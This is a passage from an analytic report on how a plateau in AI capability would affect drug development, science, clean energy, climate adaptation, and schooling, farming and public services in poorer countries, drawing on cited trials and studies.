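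Money is an obstacle at each of these steps. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* describes finance as the barrier to developing medicines for people who can't pay high prices. Industry invested well over $100 billion directly in pharmaceuticals in 2024, and drugs based on semaglutide, used for diabetes and weight loss, earned about $22 billion that year. A malaria drug can't earn nearly that much. If AI makes all drugs 15% cheaper to develop, companies will mostly use the savings to look for more drugs like semaglutide.

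AI would change almost nothing about bednet delivery. Even the generous estimate in the previous section put the possible saving at 9%, and AI has no obvious way to make the nets last longer. A model can improve the many difficult decisions made at the clinic in Nairobi, but a bednet protects a sleeping child without anyone making a decision. AI could help chemists find new insecticides as mosquitoes become resistant to the old ones, but researchers would still have to test the new nets in villages for several years.

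AI software can already look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, which helps where radiologists are scarce. The World Health Organization has recommended such software for screening since 2021. People whose X-rays are flagged still need a confirmatory test, and those with the disease need months of pills, so health workers remain essential.

A better tuberculosis vaccine would matter more, since the only one in use, BCG, dates from 1921. A candidate called M72/AS01E roughly halved the risk of disease in a mid-stage trial reported in 2018, but its phase III trial didn't start until 2024. Finding a sponsor and funding took much of those six years. A donor willing to pay could have shortened the delay, but better AI would have done little to help.

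Phase III trials for tuberculosis vaccines are also slow because researchers have to wait for enough participants to fall ill. Suppose 20,000 people take part, half of them get the vaccine, and five in every 1,000 unvaccinated people fall ill each year. If the vaccine halves the risk, there will be 50 cases a year in the unvaccinated group and 25 in the vaccinated group. A team that needs 150 cases to judge the vaccine has to wait two years after everyone has joined. AI could shorten the wait by helping to find places where the disease is more common, but researchers would still have to wait for cases to occur.

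### New antibiotics

AI probably helps drug discovery most in antibiotics, because researchers can test a proposed molecule on bacteria within days and feed the results back into the model. Drug Target Review reports, for example, that an AI platform called CAMPER designed a short protein fragment that kills staphylococcus bacteria. The work is still preclinical. Late-2026 models can also read the literature and plan the next round of experiments, so a small laboratory could search far more widely than it could ten years ago.

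But companies struggle to make money from antibiotics even after developing them successfully. Doctors rightly keep a new one in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so it sells little in its first years. The US company Achaogen went bankrupt in 2019, less than a year after the FDA approved its antibiotic plazomicin. Halving preclinical costs would save about $30 million per approved drug, based on the anti-infective figures above, which would help but wouldn't make up for such low sales.

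Governments could encourage companies to develop new antibiotics by paying for access rather than volume. The UK already pays a fixed yearly fee for certain antibiotics, no matter how often doctors prescribe them. If large countries did the same, AI's advantage in discovery would become much more valuable, because companies would have a reason to take the new molecules through trials. Without such payments, AI could find many promising compounds that nobody develops.

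### Research on ageing

Ageing research aims to slow the processes that make many diseases more common with age. Rentosertib is connected to this research because pulmonary fibrosis mostly affects older people and Insilico presents the project partly as work on the biology of ageing. AI can search large genetic and medical datasets for drug targets and estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA.

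The difficulty is proving that a treatment works. Suppose 3,000 people with a 2% yearly risk of death join a five-year trial of a drug that cuts this risk by a tenth. About 150 people would die in the placebo group and 135 in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial would have to be much larger or last much longer, and the drug company's patent might run out before the trial ended. Regulators also don't treat ageing itself as a disease, so companies usually test their drugs against a particular illness.

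A reliable biomarker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, would speed up medical progress more than any new molecule. If a blood test after one year predicted health twenty years later, a trial could finish in a fraction of the time. Researchers can build such tests now, but validating one requires showing that a treatment that improves the test result also improves later health, which takes years of follow-up. Stored blood samples from old trials could shorten that work. A plateau could last for decades, leaving time for validation, and the data would stay useful even if AI improved again.

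### Could better trials remove most of the delay?

In the optimistic case, AI will improve trials as well as molecules. It could pick better-supported targets, find patients who are likely to respond, match them to trial sites and write regulatory documents. With better biomarkers, researchers could also stop weak drugs earlier. If AI halved the time and cost of preclinical work, cut the time between trial phases by a third and halved the time for regulatory review, development would take just under six years instead of nearly ten. If phase II success also rose to 53%, the cost per approved drug would fall by about 31%, not counting any savings from shorter trials.

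That success rate has a precedent. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that Pfizer raised its phase II success rate from 19% to 53% with biomarker-based assessments. The gain is impressive, but Pfizer started far below the average of 36%, and a comparison over time at one company can't separate the effect of biomarkers from that of its other changes.

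The long-run record gives more reason for doubt. *Six decades of evidence* finds that between 80% and 91% of drugs have failed in clinical development since the 1960s, and that biology accounts for about 77% of the reported failures. Over that period, researchers gained genomics and machines that test huge numbers of compounds, yet the failure rate barely changed. AI might be the exception, but four successes out of ten in phase II are not yet evidence that it is.

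AI appears to save the most time on paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* lists companies' claims, such as Merck's claim that a first draft of a trial report now takes 80 hours instead of 180, but no outsider has replicated any of them. It usually takes 83 days to get from the end of data collection to an approved report. Even if a drug could not move past any of its three trial phases until that phase's report was approved, and AI made all three reports instant, the drug would arrive only about eight months sooner.

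Enrolling patients takes longer and is harder to automate. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI will handle writing and statistics but not starting a trial at hundreds of sites and finding patients for it. An AI system can search hospital records for suitable patients in minutes, but a nurse still has to explain the trial to them, and they have to agree and keep coming back.

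Trials can nevertheless go much faster than they usually do. In 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial found within about three months that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among severely ill Covid patients. The trial used simple forms and recruited patients in hospitals across the country, neither of which required AI. It also had plenty of patients to recruit, a drug that doctors already knew well and an outcome that took only 28 days to measure, so a tuberculosis vaccine trial could never match its speed. But the example suggests that much of the delay in ordinary trials comes from rules and habits, which health systems could change during a plateau.

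A six-year average is therefore possible but unlikely without reform. AI alone might save one to two years, mostly before human trials begin, and any further savings would depend on regulators and hospitals.

### The outlook for each cause

| Cause | Most likely outcome | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs in general | Cheaper by perhaps 10% to 20%, and one to two years faster | Clearly higher success in phase II |
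| Malaria drugs and vaccines | Slightly cheaper, little faster | More money for trials and delivery |
| Bednet delivery | Unaffected | A longer-lasting net |
| Tuberculosis | Screening cheaper, vaccines little faster | A blood test that predicts protection |
| Antibiotics | Discovery faster, supply to patients unaffected | Governments paying for access |
| Ageing | Slightly faster, with great uncertainty | A validated biomarker |

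None of these causes seems likely to become harder overall. The main risk is competition for trial sites and patients. If AI gives companies many more drug candidates but the number of sites and willing patients stays the same, trials will become more expensive. Companies with a possible blockbuster could pay for them more easily than a charity with a tuberculosis drug. Funders who care about neglected diseases may therefore achieve more by paying for trial sites in Africa and Asia than for another AI discovery platform, since profit-seeking investors have already spent billions on such platforms.

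## What would change in science, clean energy and climate?

On a plateau, AI would speed up mathematics and theoretical calculation a great deal, laboratory science moderately, and the building of clean energy only a little. The gains differ because of what has to happen after someone has an idea. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, but a chemist has to make the new material, and an energy company needs permits, loans and a connection to the grid.

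### Mathematics and theoretical physics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. Those models were unreleased, so the proof may be slightly beyond what the plateau's public models could do.

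Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that refute a general claim) made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of AI's results were therefore of other kinds, even though a computer can search for counterexamples.

Solving open math problems with AI also costs little. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. It estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI paid about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, far less than a mathematician's salary for the months such work would usually take.

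Checkable answers also help after training, because a user can let the model try thousands of problems and keep only the proofs that pass. About 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A 9% success rate is therefore excellent in mathematics, but it would be much less useful to a laboratory with 4,000 proposed materials, of which 372 work. If making and testing each material took a week, a single team would need about 77 years to test them all.

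These results will take a long time to help anyone outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some to follow if people understand the new ideas and build on them. One of the results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, removes chance from some tests for whether a number is prime, but the existing tests were already fast, so it changes nothing in practice.

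A plateau might also bring a burst of results followed by a slowdown. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that AI is using up good open problems faster than people replace them. Anyone can invent an unanswered question, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but answering most of them would teach us nothing. Even problems on a famous list can need work before they are usable. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Once a frozen model had solved what it could, the pace would depend more on how quickly people found new questions worth asking.

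Theoretical physics is in a similar position. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from working physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them on its own, for $116 in total. The team at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The model still solved 46 without web access, so it seems to have memorised much of the research literature. In preliminary results presented in September, leading models had solved only about 60% of the problems (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

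In these problems, the solver applies known techniques to a slightly new case. Someone first has to build a theory, choose a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues find current agents weak at those earlier steps. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that physicists find dull, and when a problem is too hard, they are bad at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. The team stresses that this is an impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the fact that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field.

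*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives an example of what is missing. In 1983, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the strange behaviour of electrons in a thin layer under a strong magnetic field. No computer could have handled the full problem, so he guessed a formula with the right symmetry, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Late-2026 models could probably have done the calculations that followed, but it is much less clear that they would have made the guess.

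Physicists used to give calculations like these to students as first projects. If AI does them in minutes for $3, students lose a way of learning the judgement that AI lacks. That loss matters more on a plateau than in most other futures, because the field would go on needing that judgement for decades.

### Proteins, materials and robot laboratories

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is still the clearest success of AI in laboratory science. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years, and AlphaFold's public database now contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Many matched very closely, but some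 parts predicted with high confidence were wrong, either in the overall shape or in details that matter for drug design.

AlphaFold depended on an unusual stock of data. Experimenters had been depositing protein structures in a shared archive since 1971, and it held well over 100,000 when DeepMind trained the system. The field also had a regular contest in which teams predicted structures that experimenters had found but not yet published, so everyone could see which methods worked. Few areas of science have a comparable archive or contest, and better AI wouldn't create them.

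In materials science, AI has predicted far more crystals than laboratories have made. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023), also at Google DeepMind, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and judged about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth making. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these, or about 0.2%. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Many were small variations on known materials. Even a stable crystal may not be useful to a battery maker, who also cares about how well it conducts, how long it lasts and what it costs.

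Automated laboratories could close the gap by making and testing materials without people. The best-known attempt is the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and heat powders, software identifies the product, and AI plans the next attempt. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. In about two-thirds of the reported successes, the robots had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly way than predicted, and the software had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify it. The robots were fast enough, but the software did not check their results reliably, and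 checking is the step that works best in mathematics.

Automation does better when the result is a simple number. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and had it search for cheaper recipes for making a protein outside living cells. After some 36,000 reactions, the cost of the test protein had fallen by 40%. A machine can measure each recipe's protein yield within hours, so the model could learn from each round. Late-2026 models should be better at planning such experiments, and a decade of stable AI would give laboratories time to build robots and measuring equipment around them. Laboratories would still have to wait for slow results, such as how a battery ages over ten years.

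### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on scientists. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and led their first project 1.4 years earlier.

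Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new methods, so these gaps don't show that AI triples a scientist's output. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison accounts for only some of the differences in ambition and funding. The study is also weak evidence about late-2026 models, because fewer than 1% of the papers used AI and the most common methods included much older statistical ones.

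Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing papers on a map, with similar papers close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.6% less of the map than samples of other papers. Papers citing the same AI work were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, a pattern that the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* calls "lonely crowds". The narrowing seems to happen mainly because AI methods need plenty of data, so scientists who use them concentrate on topics where data already exist.

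A 4.6% narrowing is small, and it comes from comparing samples, not total outputs. If AI did make scientists much more productive, science as a whole could still cover more ground than before. But the direction is worrying for long-term causes because neglected problems, such as a tropical crop disease that few people have studied, tend to have little data for a model to learn from.

Language models may affect science differently. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million draft papers and found that scientists posted about 24% to 89% more papers after they started using these models, depending on the field and the author's background. The largest gains went to authors who probably weren't native English speakers. Users also cited a more varied set of earlier work, in contrast to the narrowing found in the other study.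 However, polished writing was no longer a sign of good research, so reviewers who used to rely on it as a first filter now have to read more papers more carefully.

The number of papers published is a poor measure of discovery, and good evidence on discovery is scarce. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, seemed for a few months to be the best available. It reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company find 44% more new materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Nobody has yet published a sound study of the same question.

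### What faster research adds to growth

Even if AI makes scientists more productive, each discovery tends to take more work than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb calculated that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Korinek and colleagues build this into their growth model with a simple rule, in which the changes are logarithms:

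long-run change in the stock of ideas ≈ 0.35 × change in research input

In their model, research gets a fixed share of GDP, so AI increases research only as much as it enlarges the economy. In the middle case for a plateau, the economy would be 10% larger after two decades. The stock of ideas would eventually be about 3% larger, but much of that gain would come after those two decades. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% ahead by 2030.

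That is probably too low, because research contains more of the work that AI is good at than the average job does. As an illustration, suppose that half of all research spending goes on thinking, reading and calculating, and half on physical work such as running experiments. With the elasticity of 0.5 that the model uses for tasks in general, research input would change as follows:

research input = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/x)

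Here x is the output of thinking work compared with today. If AI doubled that output, research input would rise by a third. If AI made it unlimited, research input would only double, because someone would still have to run the experiments. The model assumes that ideas grow at about 1% a year without AI. After twenty years, the stock of ideas would be about 5% larger than it would have been without AI in the first case, and about 13% larger in the second.

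The second figure is an upper limit, but it is slightly more than the 10% direct gain in the middle case. How much research adds therefore depends mainly on how much of it is physical. The calculation also counts all ideas equally, though many of the new ones would be theorems with no early use.

Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound. Their model leaves out the chance that new ideas improve AI itself, which could matter enormously if progress continued but would hardly matter on a plateau. It also leaves out robots and everything after 2030. Those omissions matter more on a plateau, because it could last for decades and cheap laboratory robots would ease the physical bottleneck.

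### From a new material to a power station

Screening candidate materials can take up only a small part of a battery research project. In 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a search for a new electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries charge between its two ends. AI and conventional simulation cut 32 million candidates to 18 in about 80 hours. Chemists then chose one, made it and put it into a working test battery that could use up to 70% less lithium. The project took under nine months, so even an instant search would have saved only a few days.

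The next stage takes far longer. Researchers first described lithium iron phosphate as a battery material in 1997, and it reached nearly half of the electric car battery market in 2024. Over those 27 years, chemists had to improve its conductivity, manufacturers had to build factories, and carmakers had to learn to trust it. AI could shorten some of this, for example by predicting how a cell will age from a few weeks of data. But a material that AI finds in 2027 could easily still be a niche product in 2040.

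Better materials would also reduce only part of the cost of clean power. If panels make up a third of the cost of a solar farm, a new material that makes them 20% cheaper reduces the total cost by about 7%. By comparison, if the developer borrows the whole cost over 25 years, lowering the interest rate from 10% to 7% reduces the yearly payments by 22%. Developers in poor countries often pay such high rates because lenders fear that the currency will fall or that the state power company won't pay its bills. AI can help a bank assess a project, but it can't ensure that the power company has enough money to pay.

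In rich countries the delays come largely from permits and grid connections. SunZia, a power line that carries wind energy from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to get from proposal to the start of construction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 began operating about five years after requesting a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008. Of the projects that requested connections between 2000 and 2018, only 19% were running by the end of 2023.

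AI may help with the connection queue, because grid engineers have to study how each new plant would affect power flows, and much of that work is calculation. Google and PJM, which runs the largest American grid, announced a project of this kind in 2025. Faster studies would be a real gain, but they wouldn't settle who pays for any new equipment a plant requires or overcome opposition from landowners along the route of a new line.

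AI is more useful for getting more out of existing equipment. DeepMind reported in 2019 that forecasting the output of Google's wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by roughly 20%, because grid operators will pay more for power that arrives when promised. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimates in *Energy and AI* that sensors and AI could free as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines. Lines can carry more power on a cool, windy day than on a hot, still one, but operators who don't know a line's condition have to assume the worst conditions. Using this capacity requires no new routes or lawsuits with landowners, so it could happen within a few years.

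### Emissions avoided and electricity used

The IEA's report has a scenario that fits a plateau almost exactly, in which existing AI applications spread widely through industry, transport, buildings and power. This would cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by about 1.4 billion tonnes, equal to around 5% of emissions from energy. Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate a reduction of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year across three sectors: 1.8 billion from electricity, 0.9 to 3.0 billion from meat and dairy, and 0.5 to 0.6 billion from cars and other light vehicles.

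The higher total is less convincing as an estimate for a plateau. Most of the uncertainty comes from food, where the savings depend on AI improving meat and milk substitutes enough that many people switch. The electricity estimate assumes AI can help wind and solar farms produce up to 20% more from the same capacity, which is a lot to expect from better management alone.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA, which expects them to use about 945 by 2030. Not all of this electricity is for AI, because data centres also run email, video and banking. The table compares the emissions from data centres with the possible savings, and shows what share of those savings would be needed to offset the emissions.

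| Estimate for 2035 | Emissions AI could avoid (billion tonnes) | Emissions from data centres (billion tonnes) | Share of savings needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1.4 | 0.3, or 0.5 with very fast growth | 21%, or 36% |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2 to 5.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 7% to 50% |

AI could therefore fall well short of these hopes and still reduce emissions overall. But the savings are less certain than the added emissions. A data centre powered by gas or coal causes emissions from the day it opens, whereas the savings depend on millions of firms and households changing how they work. The IEA itself says that nothing at present ensures such wide adoption. If AI makes driving or heating cheaper, people will also do a bit more of both, and oil companies can use the same tools to find and pump oil at lower cost.

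A plateau would probably improve the balance between AI's climate benefits and its electricity use. Companies would have less reason to train ever larger models, and engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run the existing ones. The IEA projects that data centres will use between 700 and 1,700 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035. With a plateau, the total should be in the lower half of that range unless use of the models grows faster than their efficiency.

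Data centres take 1.5% of electricity worldwide, but more than a fifth in Ireland and about a quarter in Virginia. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states to restrict construction, and Linford's count was slightly higher. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

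The votes alone won't reduce emissions much, since companies can build elsewhere, perhaps where the electricity is dirtier. They matter more as a sign of how strong local opposition can be. Wind farms and power lines face many of the same objections about land and bills, and need the consent of many of the same communities. If people come to see new power lines as built for AI companies, clean energy could become harder to build.

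### Prospects for the four causes

Basic science would accelerate, though unevenly. Mathematics, theoretical physics and other fields whose work can be done entirely on a computer would gain most in the first years. Laboratory fields would gain wherever instruments can produce large amounts of reliable data. AlphaFold was trained on an open archive of experimental protein structures, which suggests that funding open experimental data in neglected fields could do more than funding another model, especially if models stopped improving.

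Energy technology would get somewhat cheaper and arrive a little sooner. Most of the early benefit would come from running grids, factories and buildings better, while new materials would matter mainly after 2040. Permit reform could easily save more time than all of AI's contributions to design.

Emissions policy would change little. Analysts can already model a carbon tax well enough, and keeping one in place is harder. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in April 2025 after a long political fight in which the quality of the modelling mattered little. Both sides of the next such fight will have the same AI tools. AI does make polluters easier to catch, because it can detect plumes of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, in satellite images. Yet the UN Environment Programme reported in 2025 that governments and companies had responded to only about 12% of its methane alerts, up from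 1% a year earlier. Detection can therefore lead to action, but most leaks continued after the alerts.

Adaptation, or preparing for the effects of a warmer climate, should gain more from AI than emissions policy. Weather suits AI well because there are decades of detailed records to learn from and forecasts can be checked every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its traditional one in February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures with about a thousandth of the energy. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) found that AI could predict floods on rivers without gauges five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system could on the day.

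Forecasts save lives only if people are warned in time. On October 29, 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest alert for the Valencia region in the early morning, but the regional government did not send a warning to people's phones until after eight in the evening. Many streets were already under water by then, and more than 200 people died. Better forecasts would make it cheaper to anticipate hazards, but they would not lower the cost of sea walls, drains and cooler housing, so that part of adaptation would change little.

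## What would change in schools, farming and public services in poorer countries?

Poorer countries are short of teachers, farm advisers, accountants and experienced officials, so cheap expert advice could help them more than it helps rich countries. In field trials so far, though, AI advice has mostly helped people who were already doing fairly well. Weather forecasts sent by text message may be the best way to reach everyone else.

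### AI tutors in African schools

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested an after-school programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, for the World Bank. Over six weeks in 2024, pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Each pair of pupils shared a computer. A teacher gave them an opening prompt instructing the AI to tutor them rather than supply answers, and walked around to keep them on task. Places were assigned at random among the pupils who had signed up.

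Researchers usually measure test gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.25 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who won a place gained 0.24 in English and 0.21 on the school's own exam, which covered the whole year's work. The median gain in trials of education programmes in poorer countries is about 0.10.

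Only 64% of the pupils with a place and 50% of the others took the final test. The effect stays positive under pessimistic assumptions about who dropped out. But leaving out the largest school cuts the gain on the whole test, which also covered computer skills, from 0.31 to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis for the World Bank and reproduced every result, so calculation errors are unlikely. The other pupils got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from up to 18 more hours of supervised English.

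A trial in Sierra Leone avoided that problem by using AI during ordinary maths lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classes, half of which used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

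Stronger pupils gained more in both trials. The Sierra Leone figures imply that a pupil one standard deviation below average in maths gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and poor reading and computer skills hold weaker pupils back. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes also gained more, and some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before.

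Nobody knows whether these gains would continue over a full school year. De Simone and colleagues project that a year of sessions would add 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations if each session helped as much as the last. That seems very unlikely. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee schools for two years. They found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year from practice software with an AI tutor, about the same as from the software alone. The typical pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised.

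An AI tutor might help more where teachers are scarce than in the United States, where pupils have other sources of help. But Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 causal studies in November 2026 and found no evidence that learning gains from AI last. In one of those studies, an AI assistant for teachers lowered results among pupils with weaker teachers.

### The cost of a year of learning

The obvious comparison for AI tutoring is teaching at the right level, in which instructors group children by what they can already do instead of by age. In Uttar Pradesh, India, the charity Pratham ran about 50 days of "learning camps" in government schools. J-PAL's *Using Learning Camps to Improve Basic Learning Outcomes of Primary School Children* reports that 49% of the children could read a paragraph or story afterwards, compared with 24% in schools without camps. Schools that received only the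 teaching materials hardly improved, which is a bad sign for AI tutoring without teachers.

Economists compare such programmes in learning-adjusted years, where one unit is what a pupil learns in a year in a top school system such as Singapore's:

learning per $100 = learning-adjusted years per pupil × 100 ÷ cost per pupil

The Nigerian pilot cost $48 per pupil. Its English gain is worth 0.3 learning-adjusted years if it lasts one year, and 0.9 if it lasts the three years of school these pupils had left. That is 0.6 to 1.9 learning-adjusted years per $100. About $15 of the cost paid for developing lesson content, which another city could reuse.

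| Programme | Cost per pupil | Learning-adjusted years per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian pilot (De Simone and colleagues) | $48 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| The same pilot with content already written | $33 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Teaching at the right level in India | Varies | Up to 3 to 4 |

The figure for India comes from Angrist, Evans and colleagues' review of more than 200 evaluations, *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently* (2024). They warn against reading much into small differences, because estimates of both costs and effects are imprecise. The older programme also works much better in some places than others. Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues found language gains of 0.70 standard deviations in Uttar Pradesh but only 0.15 in Haryana, where government teachers ran it. In Assam, Björkman Nyqvist and Guariso's *Supporting Learning In and Out of School* (2023) found no effect from the camps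 alone, but a gain of 0.11 standard deviations when children also had study groups outside school. The combined Assam programme cost $15 to $18 per pupil for each gain of 0.1 standard deviations, and the Nigerian pilot cost about $20.

AI tutoring therefore looks like a good use of money, but no better than an established programme that needs no computers. Which to choose depends on the school. A village primary school without electricity can't use Copilot, while a city secondary school with a computer lab and too few English teachers might get a lot from it. Buying computers alone would probably achieve nothing, since the review by Angrist and colleagues found that the median effect of supplying only inputs such as laptops or textbooks was zero.

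### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Few small firms in Kenya can afford a business mentor. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave half of 640 Kenyan business owners access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, set up as a local business adviser. The others received a standard business guide. Over five months, the AI adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. Firms that had been doing well before the trial earned about 15% more with the adviser, while weaker firms earned about 8% less.

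Such splits can arise by chance, and the size of this one has varied between drafts. An early version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* put the gain for stronger firms at 20%. But the difference persisted in a later version, which put it at nearly a quarter of a standard deviation.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. For example, an AI adviser might suggest that a shopkeeper cut prices, advertise more and look for a cheaper supplier. An owner who knows the shop's margins may see that lower prices would lose money and look for a cheaper supplier instead, while an owner who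 doesn't may cut prices.

The models of late 2026 could prompt an owner for the accounts before giving advice, and would probably give fewer bad suggestions. That wouldn't solve the whole problem, because acting on good advice often takes money. If the cheaper supplier sells only in bulk, an owner who can't borrow has to stay with the expensive one.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Indian farmers who depend on rain have to choose their crops before they know when the monsoon will arrive. According to the University of Chicago, they hear when it reaches the southern tip of India, then often wait for it to reach them. By then it can be too late to switch crops or plant more land.

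In 2025, the Indian government sent 38 million farmers AI-based monsoon forecasts by text message, up to four weeks before the rains. Precision Development, a nonprofit that helped deliver the forecasts, says they correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's progress north. The forecasts came from a specialised weather model rather than a chatbot.

There is little good evidence on what farmers did with the forecasts. In government phone surveys in two states, roughly a third to a half of farmers said they had changed their planting plans. But the surveys had no comparison group, and some farmers may have given the answer they thought the caller wanted.

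Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment in about 250 villages in Telangana, where researchers gave farmers a forecast of when the rains would arrive, about a month ahead. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on seed and other inputs. The University of Chicago describes substantial savings and averted losses. The forecast used an older statistical method, so the experiment shows the value of an accurate forecast but doesn't measure what AI would add.

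Even a small benefit would justify the cost. Suppose a season's messages cost ten cents per farmer and one farmer in a hundred earns an extra $20 as a result. The average benefit would be 20 cents per farmer, twice the cost.

Forecasts also require less of their users than tutors or business advisers do. Telangana now sends them over WhatsApp as local-language text, voice notes and images, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*, so farmers who can't read can use them too. Farmers still need seed, and often credit, to act on a forecast. A wrong forecast could mislead millions of them in the same week.

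AI can also identify a crop disease from a photo or explain how much fertiliser to use. A 2019 review by Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach found that earlier advice by phone had raised yields by about 4%. More specific advice might raise yields more, but it can't replace irrigation or a road to the market.

### Tax, benefits, permits and courts

Most government AI projects in poorer countries are still pilots. Jugalbandi, an Indian chatbot launched in 2023, answers questions about government benefits in local languages. India's Supreme Court has used AI to help translate tens of thousands of judgments. Both could be useful, but the number of questions answered or judgments translated doesn't show whether these tools helped anyone get a pension or a faster hearing.

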